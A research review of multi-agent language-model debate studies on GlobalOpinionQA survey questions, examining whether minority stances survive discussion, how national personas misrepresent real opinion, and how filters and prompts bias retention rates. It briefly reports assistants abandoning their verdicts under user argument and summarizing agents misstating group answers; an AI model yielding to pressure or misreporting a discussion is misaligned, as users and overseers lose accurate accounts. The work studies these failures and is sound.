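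They also tested whether taking a position protects an assistant from persuasion. When an assistant had stayed neutral with an undecided user, a user with a side won it over in 77% to 84% of conversations, depending on which model played the user. When it had taken a side, a user who argued the opposite changed its verdict in 59% to 71%. This suggests that whichever side argues more in a deliberation test would easily win over undecided agents. However, some of the apparent persuasion is noise, because repeating a conversation under identical settings produced the same verdict only 79.1% of the time.

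A conversation with one user differs from a group discussion, and an assistant trained to help users may defer to them more than to other agents. Still, the results are a strong reason not to treat an agent's multiple-choice answer as evidence that it will defend that answer. If most agents give way to sustained argument from either side, the larger side may win simply because it has more speakers.

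### Keeping the options for scoring

The multiple-choice format still has advantages. Anyone who scores a ticked option gets the same result, whereas free text needs interpretation. In Röttger and colleagues' study, two researchers disagreed about how to classify 18 of the 100 invalid replies. When Nogueira and colleagues gave 300 conversations to four judging models, all four agreed on 70.3% of them. Fixed options also let researchers compare many models on the same terms, which is why *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Political Compass Test while conceding that the format misses much of what an open answer would include. Finally, the share of people who chose an answer is known only for the listed options, and a test maker needs that figure to show that a stance is in the minority among real people.

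A sensible compromise is to let agents argue in free text but have them choose from the survey's options when they answer privately. This keeps the retention rate exact and the answers tied to the survey. If the test maker also assigns the stances, a model's tendency to avoid giving its own opinion matters less.

Multiple-choice answers can misrepresent what happened during a deliberation. Suppose four agents support limits on Chinese students and one opposes them, and the discussion brings all five to a new position: no general limit, but checks on students in military research. When the agents answer the question again, the four may choose "somewhat support" and the fifth "somewhat oppose". The score would show that nobody changed sides, although all five now agree. If the fifth agent instead counted the checks as limits and chose "somewhat support", the score would show that the dissenter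 had given in.

The test maker can catch this by having each agent write its position in a few sentences before it ticks an option, and by adding "none of these" to the list. A second model that hasn't seen the ticks can then assign each statement to an option, much as Grief-Albert and colleagues sorted free replies into Pew's categories. If the statement and the tick disagree, the run needs a closer look before it counts as survival or loss. The test maker has to report "none of these" separately because there is no human share to compare it with.

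Asking the private question in several wordings would show whether an agent's answer is stable enough to score. A follow-up like Pew's question about casualties could test whether a supporter's agreement is conditional. These additions make each run longer, and they must also be included in the control runs, because writing out a position may change the answer that follows.

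## Agents with national personas debate GlobalOpinionQA questions

Baltaji and colleagues gave each agent a nationality and had the agents debate questions from GlobalOpinionQA, mostly on international relations. The agents argued in free text and then chose privately from the survey's options. The design assumes that an agent told to be Italian will hold a view common among Italians and keep it when four other agents disagree.

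### From eleven countries to five seats

All the agents ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. For each question, the researchers created agents for the countries with human answers in the bank. They first had each agent answer alone, telling it that the other participants wouldn't see its reply. They then compared this private answer with the country's answer distribution and removed agents whose answers didn't fit.

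Five of the remaining agents then discussed the question. Another agent, the chat manager, decided who spoke next, and the discussion ended when any agent asked to stop. The manager summarised what the agents had written and reported a group answer. Finally, an assistant agent asked each of the five the question again in private. The agents had instructions to debate and defend their perspective in about half of the roughly 2,100 discussions, and to collaborate in the rest.

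One question was whether people would favour or oppose admitting Ukraine to the European Union in the next ten years. Eight of eleven national agents favoured admission in private, while the French, Hungarian and Italian agents opposed it. The researchers grouped the Italian agent with Bulgarian, Polish, Slovak and Spanish agents, all in favour. The Italian agent argued that Ukraine's economy was weak, that its politics were unstable and that membership could raise tensions with Russia. The Spanish agent then introduced itself as French and argued for admission. The group answered "favour", and the Italian agent gave the same answer in private afterwards.

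The Italian agent's stance therefore disappeared from both the group answer and its own private answer, but the closing summary of the debate still listed its objections. The summary also attributed an argument for admission to a French agent, although no French agent took part in the debate and the French agent that answered privately had opposed admission.

### Sorting groups by entropy

To vary how much the groups disagreed, Baltaji and colleagues sorted them by Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly answers are spread across the options:

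S = −Σ p(o) log₂ p(o),

where p(o) is the share of the five agents that chose option o. If four agents choose one option and the fifth chooses another, then

S = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.722.

Five agents can split over a question in seven ways, each with a different entropy. For each question, the researchers chose a group with the rarest available split, so that unanimous groups wouldn't dominate. The table gives the number of debates for each split and the retention rate of agents that no other agent agreed with at the start.

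| Initial split | Entropy | Debates | Retention rate of agents alone in their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0 | 389 | |
| 4 to 1 | 0.72 | 226 | 54.05% |
| 3 to 2 | 0.97 | 214 | |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 1.37 | 80 | 45.45% |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 1.52 | 64 | 36.67% |
| 2, 1, 1 and 1 | 1.92 | 44 | 35.38% |
| All different | 2.32 | 34 | 25.61% |

Agents were less likely to keep their answers in groups with more disagreement, but disagreement may not be the cause. A group can give five different answers only if the question has at least five options, so the rows of the table contain different questions. An agent that answers again at random is also more likely to pick a new answer from five options than from two.

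Entropy also doesn't depend on what the options mean. Four agents that call air pollution a "very big problem" and one that calls it a "moderately big problem" have an entropy of 0.72, the same as the five agents in the Ukraine debate. Some of the study's lone dissenters may therefore have held a milder version of the majority's view. A test maker who uses these classes should first merge the options into sides, as with the question on Chinese students.

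### How often agents changed their answers

The study exists in two versions with different figures. *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024), the workshop version, reports that 46.54% of lone dissenters kept their answer, which means about 53% changed it. Majority members in the same groups changed theirs in 46.35% of cases. The gap between lone dissenters and the four-member majority was therefore about 7 points, compared with about 15 in the revised version, *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*. All other figures given here come from the revised version.

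The table shows the debates in the revised version. The last column is the product of the two before it and gives the share of all agents in the row that moved to the group answer.

| Agent's position at the start | Changed its answer | Changers that adopted the group answer | All agents that moved to the group answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone against four | 45.95% | 88.24% | 40.5% |
| One of two against three | 43.54% | 79.12% | 34.4% |
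| One of three against two | 31.30% | 69.23% | 21.7% |
| One of four against one | 31.26% | 67.87% | 21.2% |
| Unanimous group | 14.53% | 59.78% | 8.7% |

The 45.95% should not all be attributed to conformity, because agents whose four groupmates had all agreed with them beforehand still changed their answers in 14.53% of cases. Some of these changes are probably the model's ordinary inconsistency. Some may come from the wording, because only the second private request included the instruction to "think step by step". An agent could also have raised a point during the discussion that none had considered.

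Majority members are a stricter comparison for lone dissenters because they read the same messages in the same debates. Nearly a third of them changed their answers, even with three allies. The remaining gap of 14.7 points is too large to be chance, since its margin of error is roughly 7 points, but being outnumbered may not explain all of it. Dissenters and majority members started from different answers, and the model may favour one of those answers regardless of persona. If GPT-3.5-Turbo tends to favour Ukraine's admission, an Italian opponent could drift back to that view without any pressure, while a Bulgarian supporter would already hold it. The study has no control in which the same agents answer again without a discussion, so it can't separate drift from pressure.

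The 88.24% figure also needs careful interpretation. On a question with two options, an agent that changes its answer can only switch to the other option. An opponent of admission who changes sides must favour it, and will match the group answer whenever the group reports the majority's view. A high figure in this column is therefore partly automatic and is weak evidence of whether dissenters were following the group.

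### Group answers that nobody started with

The same percentages show that the group answer was often not the majority's. A majority member can move to the group answer only if it differs from the answer the majority had privately chosen. Among members of four-agent majorities, 21.2% made this move. Another 15.1% kept their original answer even though the group's was different (22.0% of all who kept their answer). Together, at least 36% of these majority members were in a group whose reported answer differed from the one four of its five members had privately chosen.

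Lone dissenters seem to have done surprisingly well by the standard of minority survival. When a dissenter kept its answer, the group reported the same answer 46.67% of the time, so the dissenter's stance became the group answer in at least a quarter of the debates.

But unanimous groups, which had no dissenter to persuade the others, produced a similar result. At least about 20% of their members were in groups that reported an answer none of the five had given in private. Baltaji and colleagues acknowledge that the summarizing agents sometimes misstated the group's answer, even though the prompt included the options, and recommend that humans check this step. Agents may also have argued for something other than their private answer. A group reporting a lone dissenter's answer is therefore weak evidence of persuasion until someone has read the transcript or counted the agents' final private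 votes.

Baltaji and colleagues treat differences between what agents said in the discussion and what they answered in private as a further sign of peer pressure. Human participants in conformity experiments also say one thing in public and another in private. However, the average rate of such differences was 0.73 among lone dissenters that kept their private answer and 0.84 among agents that kept theirs in unanimous groups. Unanimous groups have no opposing camp, so the measure can't mainly reflect pressure from a majority.

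Telling agents to defend their views helped lone dissenters keep their answers only a little, if at all. They did so in 54.05% of debates and 48.66% of collaborative discussions, but the margin of error on that 5.4-point difference is about 9 points. Other lapses were rarer in debates. Agents claimed a nationality they didn't have about once in 200 messages when collaborating and less than once in 1,000 when debating. Answers that matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything said in the discussion made up 1.64% of final private answers after collaboration and 1.1% after debate. The abstract's claim that debate instructions increased inconsistency fits the workshop version's figures but not these.

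### The first speaker

The agent that spoke first had an outsize influence on the group answer, more so in collaborative discussions than in debates, and less so when the group's initial answers were more varied. If the chat manager picks a member of the majority to speak first, the minority stance starts at a further disadvantage. A test maker can control for this by having the dissenter speak first in a fixed share of the runs and reporting those runs separately.

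Even dissenters who opened the discussion often abandoned their private answer in their first message, before any other agent had written anything. Baltaji and colleagues attribute this to perceived peer pressure. They argue that the opening agent, which knew the other agents' nationalities, adjusted to the views it expected from them.

A simpler explanation could be that an agent with a rare answer reverts to the model's default answer as soon as it gets a new prompt. First speakers tended to move towards the most common private answer, which is probably also the model's default, since one model produced all the private answers. The debate prompt was also quite different from the private one, as it asked the agent to take a stance and supply compelling arguments. A test maker could distinguish the two explanations by giving the opening agent the same debate prompt with the other nationalities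 left out. If the agent changes its answer just as often, expected disagreement isn't the cause.

### The comparison with Asch

Baltaji and colleagues compare their results with the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s. Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after several others, who were secretly working for him, had all given the same wrong answer. Many participants went along with the error, but far fewer did when even one other person disagreed with the majority.

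Like Asch's participants, the agents in the table above changed to the group answer most often when they were lone dissenters. But having an ally made little difference, since agents in a minority of two changed their answers in 43.54% of cases, compared with 45.95% for agents that were alone, and the 2.4-point gap is well within the margin of error. In Hao and colleagues' factual debates, by contrast, agents with a single ally were much less likely to change to the group answer.

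Baltaji and colleagues suggest that agents don't clearly separate their own role from the rest of the conversation. Other agents' messages are more text in the prompt, and each stance may influence the model in proportion to how often it appears, with no additional influence from a united majority or from a break in it. This would explain why any view voiced in the discussion seemed to have some effect. They didn't test this explanation, and the design allows another. The ally always spoke in Asch's experiments, but in these discussions the manager chose the speakers and any agent could end the conversation, so an ally might never have said anything. For example, the published transcript of the Ukraine debate contains no message from the Slovak agent. A fair test of whether allies help would guarantee each agent at least one turn.

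Asch's participants could also see that the majority was wrong, whereas the question about Ukraine has no correct answer.

### Whether a persona agent holds its country's view

The experiment is about national opinion only if the agents' starting answers resemble those of real people. When Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic model how someone from Russia would answer a question about sex between unmarried adults, the model's answers did not resemble those of real Russians.

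| Answer | Russian respondents | Model answering as a Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 42.1% | 0.5% |
| Morally unacceptable | about 31% | 73.9% |

Of these two answers, Russians more often chose "morally acceptable", but the persona almost never did. When the model was prompted to explain its answer, its output cited traditional family values and Orthodox morality and concluded that "most Russians" would disapprove. The request was about "someone from Russia", but the model gave the answer it wrongly attributed to the majority.

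The error would also create a disagreement between countries that the survey doesn't contain. About 31% of Americans condemned sex between unmarried adults, the same share as in Russia. A debate between an American and a Russian persona could still easily turn into a clash between liberal and traditional morality, with the Russian agent outnumbered and under pressure. If its stance disappeared, the test would record the loss of a national viewpoint that most Russians never held.

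A persona can also take a different side depending on how the test maker signals its nationality. Another of Durmus and colleagues' questions asked whether the government should be able to prevent people from publicly calling for violent protests. In Turkey, 57% of respondents said yes. When asked in English how someone from Turkey would respond, the model also answered yes, citing Turkish deference to authority among its reasons. When asked the question in Turkish without a persona, its answer favored free speech. A test maker could therefore use the same model to build two Turkish agents that would argue against each other.

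Adding more personal details doesn't reliably fix this. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) used the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US voters, to test GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Each persona combined up to four traits (sex, race, education and religion). When personas had at most three of these traits, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model mostly chose the option that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. Once the researchers added religion, the most common answer across the personas became that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. About half of the human respondents had chosen the permissive option and 23% the restrictive one.

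In a real survey, the answers of all the religious groups must add up to the answers of the whole sample. The personas' answers don't, so a test maker can't assume that adding detail to a persona makes it more accurate. The choice to mention or omit an agent's religion may also determine which side the agent takes.

### Personas that agree too much with their own group

A persona can get its group's most common answer right and still misrepresent the group by giving that answer too often. Li and colleagues measured this with the variation ratio, the share of a group that doesn't choose its most common answer. They counted a group as nearly unanimous if the ratio was below 0.05, meaning more than 95% gave the same answer. The table shows how many of the 395 trait combinations met that condition.

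| Source of the answers | Abortion | Unauthorised immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 80% | close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 40% | close to 100% |

The human figures probably overstate how united these groups are. The sample had 6,475 people, or about 16 per combination, and a combination with only one respondent is unanimous by definition. The real gap between people and personas is therefore likely wider than the table shows. The smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, showed more variety than the larger ones but was less accurate on abortion.

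Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on how models earn their rewards. Suppose that a share pᵢ of a group holds opinion i, and that a model gives that opinion with probability qᵢ. The chance that its answer matches a randomly chosen member is

U = Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ p₁,

where p₁ is the share that holds the most common opinion. The model reaches this maximum by giving the most common opinion every time. In a group that splits 60 to 40, a model that reproduced the split would match a random member 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always chose the larger side would match 60% of the time. Under such a reward, ignoring the minority is the best strategy.

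The argument applies to training that scores each reply by whether it matches. It doesn't apply to the earlier training on text prediction, because the usual loss there is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, which would mean reproducing the 60 to 40 split. The flattening therefore probably comes more from the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Williams and colleagues also describe the lack of diversity as a particular problem of instruction-tuned models.

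In their own experiment with World Values Survey questions, Williams and colleagues drew 500 answers per question from each persona. The personas' average answers were usually closer to the human distribution than those of the same model without a persona, but they varied even less, and often collapsed into a single stereotyped answer. OpinionGPT, a model with separate versions trained on Reddit posts from different groups, gave more varied answers than the personas did. But its answers often varied more than those of real people, which would overstate how much a group disagrees. It was also worse than the personas at reproducing which opinions go together.

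Models may give the least varied portrayals of the groups whose dissent a test is most likely to examine. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had five open models write self-descriptions as people of different races and genders. The descriptions varied less for nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas than for others, and up to 10.5% of the Hispanic personas' texts weren't in English, although every prompt was. Self-descriptions aren't political opinions, but an agent that relies on a few group traits to describe itself may well do the same in a debate.

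Lutz and colleagues also had the models answer 100 questions from OpinionQA as members of eight groups. The answers came closer to those of real Americans when the prompt presented the persona's traits as an interview, or implied them through a name such as "Ms. Garcia", than when it stated them outright. A test maker can make either change just by rewording the prompt. A larger model does not necessarily produce a better persona, since the best results came from OLMo-2-7B, which has about a tenth as many parameters as the largest model tested.

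### Richer survey profiles

If a label gives the model too little information, the test maker can supply a real respondent's answers to other questions. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. The researchers used a European survey of people aged 50 and over, and built two agents for each of several thousand respondents in France, Germany and Spain. One agent received seven demographic facts, such as age, income and marital status. The other also received the person's answers to about 175 survey questions. Each agent then predicted that person's answer to a question the researchers had left out.

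Across 15 questions on health, work, money and satisfaction with life, the average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.422 for the demographic agents and 0.280 for those with full profiles. Full profiles reduced the distance by an average of 29% per question, but on average 28% of the agents' answers would still have to change for the distributions to match. The agents with full profiles did clearly better on 12 questions and no better on the other three, which concerned changes in memory, depression and satisfaction with life.

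Matching a distribution of answers is easier than matching individuals' answers. On whether people expected to be working full time after the age of 63, the correlation between the agents' predictions and the respondents' own answers was 0.08 when the agents were given demographic facts and 0.28 when they were given full profiles. An agent used in a test to represent a particular dissenter would therefore often give an opinion that person doesn't hold.

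Answers at the ends of a scale remained the hardest to reproduce. On questions answered from 0 to 100, both kinds of agent overestimated the low answers and underestimated the high ones. On a question about financial risk, the agents with full profiles also never answered "don't know". Minority stances are often extreme answers or "don't know", so a profile that improves the average answer may still fail to produce the dissenter a test needs.

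The study has limits as a guide to political deliberation. Its questions concern retirement and personal circumstances. Privacy rules restricted the researchers to models they could run themselves, so the main results come from one fairly small model, Qwen 3 14B. Some of the left-out questions were also closely related to questions covered by the 175 answers, which would have made them easier to predict than a person's view on a new dispute.

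### Why filtering by fit can remove dissenters

Baltaji and colleagues' filter addresses part of this problem. If a Russian persona condemns sex outside marriage because of a stereotype, comparing its answer with the distribution of Russian responses can expose the error before the discussion begins. But the filter checks each answer separately, and a single unusual answer may come from an inaccurate persona or from a faithful portrayal of someone with a minority view.

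The filter uses cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly one distribution predicts another. For an agent that gives the single answer o, the loss against the distribution of country c reduces to

L = −log₂ P_c(o),

so the loss rises as the answer becomes rarer in that country. The table applies this to the question about democracy and a strong economy, on the simplifying assumption that everyone who didn't choose the economy chose democracy.

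| Persona and answer | Share of the country | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| American, democracy | 58.8% | 0.77 |
| American, economy | 41.2% | 1.28 |
| Russian, economy | 83.08% | 0.27 |
| Russian, democracy | 16.92% | 2.56 |

With an illustrative cut-off of 1, the filter keeps only answers shared by at least half of the country, so it would remove every American agent that put the economy first. A model that reproduced American opinion perfectly would lose 41% of its American agents, while a model that always answered "democracy" would lose none. The filter therefore favours the kind of flattened persona that Li and colleagues describe. A cut-off of 1.5 would keep the American dissenters but still exclude the Russian ones.

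Under a strict cut-off, the only disagreement left in a group is between countries, so the test can't show whether Americans who put the economy first would be heard in a discussion among Americans.

The Ukraine example suggests that the filter removed agents on both sides. A cross beside the German agent's "favour" apparently marks it as unrepresentative of Germans. Three agents opposed admission, yet Baltaji and colleagues list only unanimous and 4-to-1 groups as possible for this question. If two opponents had passed the filter, a 3-to-2 group would also have been possible, so it seems that the Italian agent was the only opponent left. The French and Hungarian agents may have misjudged their countries, or they may have expressed views that many French people and Hungarians held, and the filter doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

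If a persona almost always gives the same answer, the filter can remove a whole country. A cut-off that admitted only the leading Russian answer on sex outside marriage, "morally acceptable", would reject about 199 of every 200 Russian agents, because the persona chose that answer only 0.5% of the time. The discussion would keep the countries that the model represents well and lose those it stereotypes, along with any disagreement they might have brought.

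Selecting agents by a single answer may also make them look less steady than they are. Suppose a persona answers "oppose" in 60% of attempts and "favour" in 40%, and the filter admits it only when it answers "oppose". If the admitted agents answer again with the same probabilities, 40% of them will switch to "favour" without any discussion. An agent that gives its admitted answer in 90% of attempts will change only 10% of the time. If dissenters in the debates tended to hold answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo gave less consistently, part of the gap between them and the majority came from the filter.

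A test maker can avoid most of these problems by checking the persona rather than the individual answer. Each persona would answer the question privately perhaps 100 times, and the test maker would compare its distribution of answers with the country's. An American persona that chose the economy in 38 of 100 attempts would pass, and the test maker could then include agents with either answer in whatever proportion the test required. A persona that chose it only once would fail, even though its other 99 answers matched the national majority. The test maker can assign the stance directly to a persona that fails. The test maker should also publish how many agents of each nationality and opinion the check removed.

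## Agents without personas debate GlobalOpinionQA questions

Qian had language models debate GlobalOpinionQA questions without personas, so no agent spoke for a country or could misrepresent one. Qian told each model to give its own considered position rather than predict how survey respondents would answer. The models disagreed readily when instructed to, but they rarely changed the option they first chose.

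### Screening the bank for questions worth debating

Many survey questions make no sense when put to a language model. To find usable ones, three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) read GlobalOpinionQA's questions in file order and labelled each as asking for an opinion or asking about the respondent's experiences, habits or identity. A question passed if at least two models labelled it an opinion question, which excluded, for example, a question about foreign travel in the last five years. Qian then removed questions that assume an unnamed country, such as whether elected officials in "your country" care what ordinary people think. Sixty questions remained, and the main study used 50 of them, drawn at random before any debates.

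The bank contains at least 60 debatable questions, 2.3% of the total, and possibly many more. The paper doesn't report how many questions the three models examined. They worked through the file in order, and the round number suggests that the screening may have stopped when it had produced enough. A test maker could estimate how many questions are usable by screening a random sample. If 80 of 200 questions passed, the pass rate would be 40% with a margin of error of about 7 points, which implies roughly 850 to 1,200 usable questions in the bank.

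A question can pass this screen and still be unsuitable for a test of minority survival. Seven of the 50 are about named political figures, including Hillary Clinton as a presidential candidate and Ban Ki-moon as UN Secretary-General. One asks whether US aid to Egypt is mostly military, which is largely a matter of fact. Another begins "And of the items you mentioned as very important", although the agent hasn't mentioned any. Some questions still include options such as "Missing; Not available", which are codes from the survey file, not answers. The screen also doesn't test whether people disagree about the question or whether the models do, so a test maker would need to check both.

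### Two or three members, three tones

Qian calls each group of models a committee and each agent in it a member. The same-model committee had three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. The same-family committee combined Terra with two related models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. The mixed committee combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba and Inkling from Thinking Machines.

Every member first answered alone, choosing an option and writing a paragraph of reasons. In the two-member debates, each pair within a committee alternated for four turns. The three-member debates ran for five turns, with the order of speakers drawn in advance. At each turn, the speaker read the question, all participants' initial answers, the earlier replies and the message it had to answer. It then wrote a reply, rated its agreement with that message, and gave its current option and position. The other members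 saw only the reply.

Each turn also had a friendly, hostile or neutral tone. In a friendly turn, the speaker had instructions to look for common ground and concede points readily when the other side had merit. In a hostile turn, it had instructions to stress-test every position, including its own, and not to agree merely to reach a consensus. Neutral turns had no extra instruction. The same member could be friendly in one reply and hostile in the next.

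### Agreement in the replies

In the first of five measurements, the member rated how much it agreed with the message it had answered, on a four-level scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The table gives the results for the two-member debates.

| Committee | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Leaning disagreement, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
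| Same model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% |
| Same family | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 23.0% |
| Mixed | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 43.7% |

Across debates of both sizes, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Most replies also expressed strong agreement when the instructions didn't specify a tone. Under hostile instructions, copies of one model mostly gave qualified agreement, while models from different companies were much more likely to disagree on balance. Only nine of 7,797 replies expressed strong disagreement.

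These ratings concern the other member's message, not the survey question. In one debate, Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl, so neither held a minority stance. Terra, under a hostile instruction, still challenged Inkling's claims that university is equally important for everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling largely accepted both corrections but kept its answer.

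The second measurement tested whether the members' ratings matched their written replies. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model that was not on any of the committees, rated a sample of replies without seeing the members' ratings or the tone instructions. Its ratings matched the members' in 81.8% to 92.2% of cases, and a human check confirmed Gemini's rating for 43 of 50 replies. The tone instructions therefore changed what the members wrote as well as how they rated it.

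### Changed answers from turn to turn

The third measurement compared the option each member chose on a turn with the one it chose on its previous turn or, on its first turn, with its initial answer. In the two-member debates, members switched options in only 4.1% to 5.2% of these comparisons, depending on the committee.

Many of the switches happened when a member conceded. When one member rated its own reply as leaning disagreement and the other then strongly agreed with that reply, the second member changed its option every time in the same-model and same-family committees, and 55% of the time in the mixed one. Each committee had only 16 to 20 such turns. The link is also partly automatic, because members wrote the rating and the option in one output, and the prompt required the option to be consistent with the reply.

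The average of 4% to 5% also combines turns that followed pushback with the many that followed agreement. Qian's counts imply that after a reply of leaning disagreement, members switched options in 20% to 25% of turns in the same-model and same-family committees, and in about 12% in the mixed one. Most members kept their answers after meeting opposition, but they switched far more often than the average suggests.

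### Why a stated answer holds

The fourth measurement used the probabilities that Qwen and Inkling assigned to their possible answers. Before a turn, the model received the same discussion in a separate request for a single option letter, with its reasoning switched off. The probability it assigned to the letter of its current answer indicates how likely it was to repeat that answer in that context.

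Once a member had taken part in the debate, this probability hardly changed. Between turns, it rose from 92.1% to 95.5% for Qwen and from 96.3% to 96.9% for Inkling. Even after pushback, it rose only 3.0 points for Qwen and fell only 1.3 points for Inkling.

The large change in the models' probabilities came before the first reply. Given only the question, Qwen assigned an average probability of 45.9% to the option it chose as its initial answer. Just before its first turn, with that answer now in the prompt, it assigned 93.0%. Inkling's average rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes the jump to the model's having stated an answer and excludes these first turns from the averages.

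Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of effect more directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B model 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. A second prompt then gave advice supposedly from another model and either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time with the first answer hidden and 13.1% of the time with it shown. With the first answer shown and the advice left blank, Gemma never changed its answer.

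The jump in the debates may have other causes. The later request also contained the other member's initial answer, which would often have supported the same option. Qwen had chosen its initial answer after reasoning, while the probability requests allowed none, so 45.9% may understate how strongly it would have favoured that option after thinking. A request containing only the question and Qwen's own initial answer would isolate the effect of that answer. Without that control, a retention rate from a test that shows agents their earlier answers partly measures their consistency with the text in their prompt.

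A member can also keep its option while agreeing less with its reasons for choosing it. Qian showed Qwen and Inkling their earlier position paragraphs and had them rate their agreement from 1 to 7, once after the other member's argument and once after procedural filler of about the same length. When both sides were leaning towards disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's ratings barely differed, at 6.97 and 6.84. A test that recorded only the selected options would miss Qwen's drop in agreement.

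### From the first answer to the last

The fifth measurement compared each member's initial option with the one it gave at its last turn. The two matched in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases, depending on the committee and the number of debaters. Members changed their option no more often in three-member debates, even though these were longer and exposed each member to a second peer.

A retention rate above 90% doesn't by itself show that minority stances survive, because the rate depends on how often members disagreed at the start, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose that in 100 two-member debates only ten pairs start with different options, and in each of those ten, one member adopts the other's option. Ten of the 200 final answers have changed, so the retention rate is 95%, even though no disagreement remains.

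The real debates were less one-sided than that. In 9% to 17% of the sampled two-member turns, a member leaned towards disagreeing with a reply that itself leaned towards disagreement. The member switched options in at most 3.1% of those turns, so some disputes persisted. But members can dispute each other's reasons while holding the same option, so a test maker would have to report retention separately for members whose initial options differed.

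Scores for discussion quality can't replace this count, because agents who never change their answers can still produce a respectful and responsive transcript. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* had groups of six Korean personas discuss policy questions, and two judging models scored the transcripts. Discussions in which nobody changed sides scored 1.95 out of 2 for respect and 0.96 out of 1 for responding to others' points, compared with 1.25 and 0.85 for discussions in which 47% of agents changed sides.

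### Opposition on instruction

Members might have kept their answers because other members so often agreed with them. To test this, Qian returned to 300 points in the mixed committee's two-member debates and told one member to oppose the main conclusion of the message it was answering. The other member replied without knowing about the instruction, and the debate ended there. The table compares this reply with the same member's reply at that point in the ordinary debate.

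| The responding member | Ordinary debate | Forced opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Reported strong agreement | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Reported leaning disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Changed its option | 6.4% | 7.7% |

Forced opposition changed the conversation substantially but had little or no effect on the answers. If the cases were independent, the margin of error on the 1.3-point difference would be about 4 points, so a small effect is still possible. The member also faced only one opposing reply. When Nogueira and colleagues had users argue with assistants for five turns, the assistants changed their verdicts far more often.

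Qian suggests that members seldom persuade one another because they answer from the same prompt and much the same knowledge, so an opponent rarely raises anything new. One of the few concessions fits this account. Asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, Terra first chose "not a moral issue", then switched to "morally acceptable" after Inkling replied that the first option could sound like an evasion in an ordinary survey. Terra had accepted a new reading of the question, but its view that such relationships are legitimate hadn't changed. Qian recommends giving members different information or tools, but leaves testing this to future work.

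### No surveyed minority in the debate

These debates used only the questions and answer options from GlobalOpinionQA. The human answer distributions were not used to choose the questions, assign positions or judge the results. Each member defended the answer its model produced, so members disagreed only when different models, or copies of one model, gave different answers.

Many stances that people hold may therefore never have come up in the discussion. In the published exchange on homosexuality, for example, neither member argued that it is morally unacceptable. The exchange therefore provides no evidence about whether that stance would survive discussion, and running more exchanges between models that both reject it would not provide any.

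The small group sizes are another limit, because a two-member debate can have a disagreement but no minority. One member of a three-member committee can be outnumbered, but the paper doesn't report results separately for each initial split. The high retention rate could therefore come mostly from members that agreed with one another from the start.

The forced-opposition experiment could be adapted to test whether a minority stance survives debate. The instructed member would defend a minority stance from the survey data against two or more others for several turns, then give its private answer. Qian tracked only the member that received the opposition, so the published results don't show what happens to an assigned dissenter.

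### Why the national personas changed more often

Baltaji and colleagues used questions from the same bank and found much more change. Their lone dissenters switched answers in about 46% of debates. Their unanimous groups are the fairer comparison, because many of Qian's agents probably started in agreement too. Agents in those groups changed their answers 14.53% of the time, compared with 3.4% to 7.8% in the debates without personas.

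The two studies differ in at least six ways that could explain the gap.

| | Baltaji and colleagues | Qian |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3.5-Turbo in every seat | Five newer models that reason before answering |
| Personas | National | None |
| Agents in a discussion | Five | Two or three |
| Initial disagreement | Groups selected to vary it | Whatever the models produced |
| Agent's earlier answer | Apparently visible only if the agent repeated it in the discussion | In the prompt at every turn |
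| Final answer | A separate private question | In the same output as the last reply |

Newer models alone probably don't explain the difference. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude-Haiku-5.5, and measured stances with private questions before and after discussion. Each group had three agents on each side. When agents started from their own survey answers and the prompt didn't restate those answers, 40% to 49% changed sides, depending on the model. These models ran with reasoning switched off, however, so reasoning may still have made the models in Qian's debates steadier.

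Personas could have lowered retention because agents given one may drift back to the model's default answer, where agents without personas already start. In the Korean study, agents changed sides almost as often when they wrote three turns without seeing anyone else's (39% to 44%) as in discussion (41% to 50%), which fits drift better than peer pressure. But a persona doesn't have to reduce retention. Wan and colleagues found that groups with a "stubborn" persona kept much more varied stances than groups with an open-minded persona or no such instructions.

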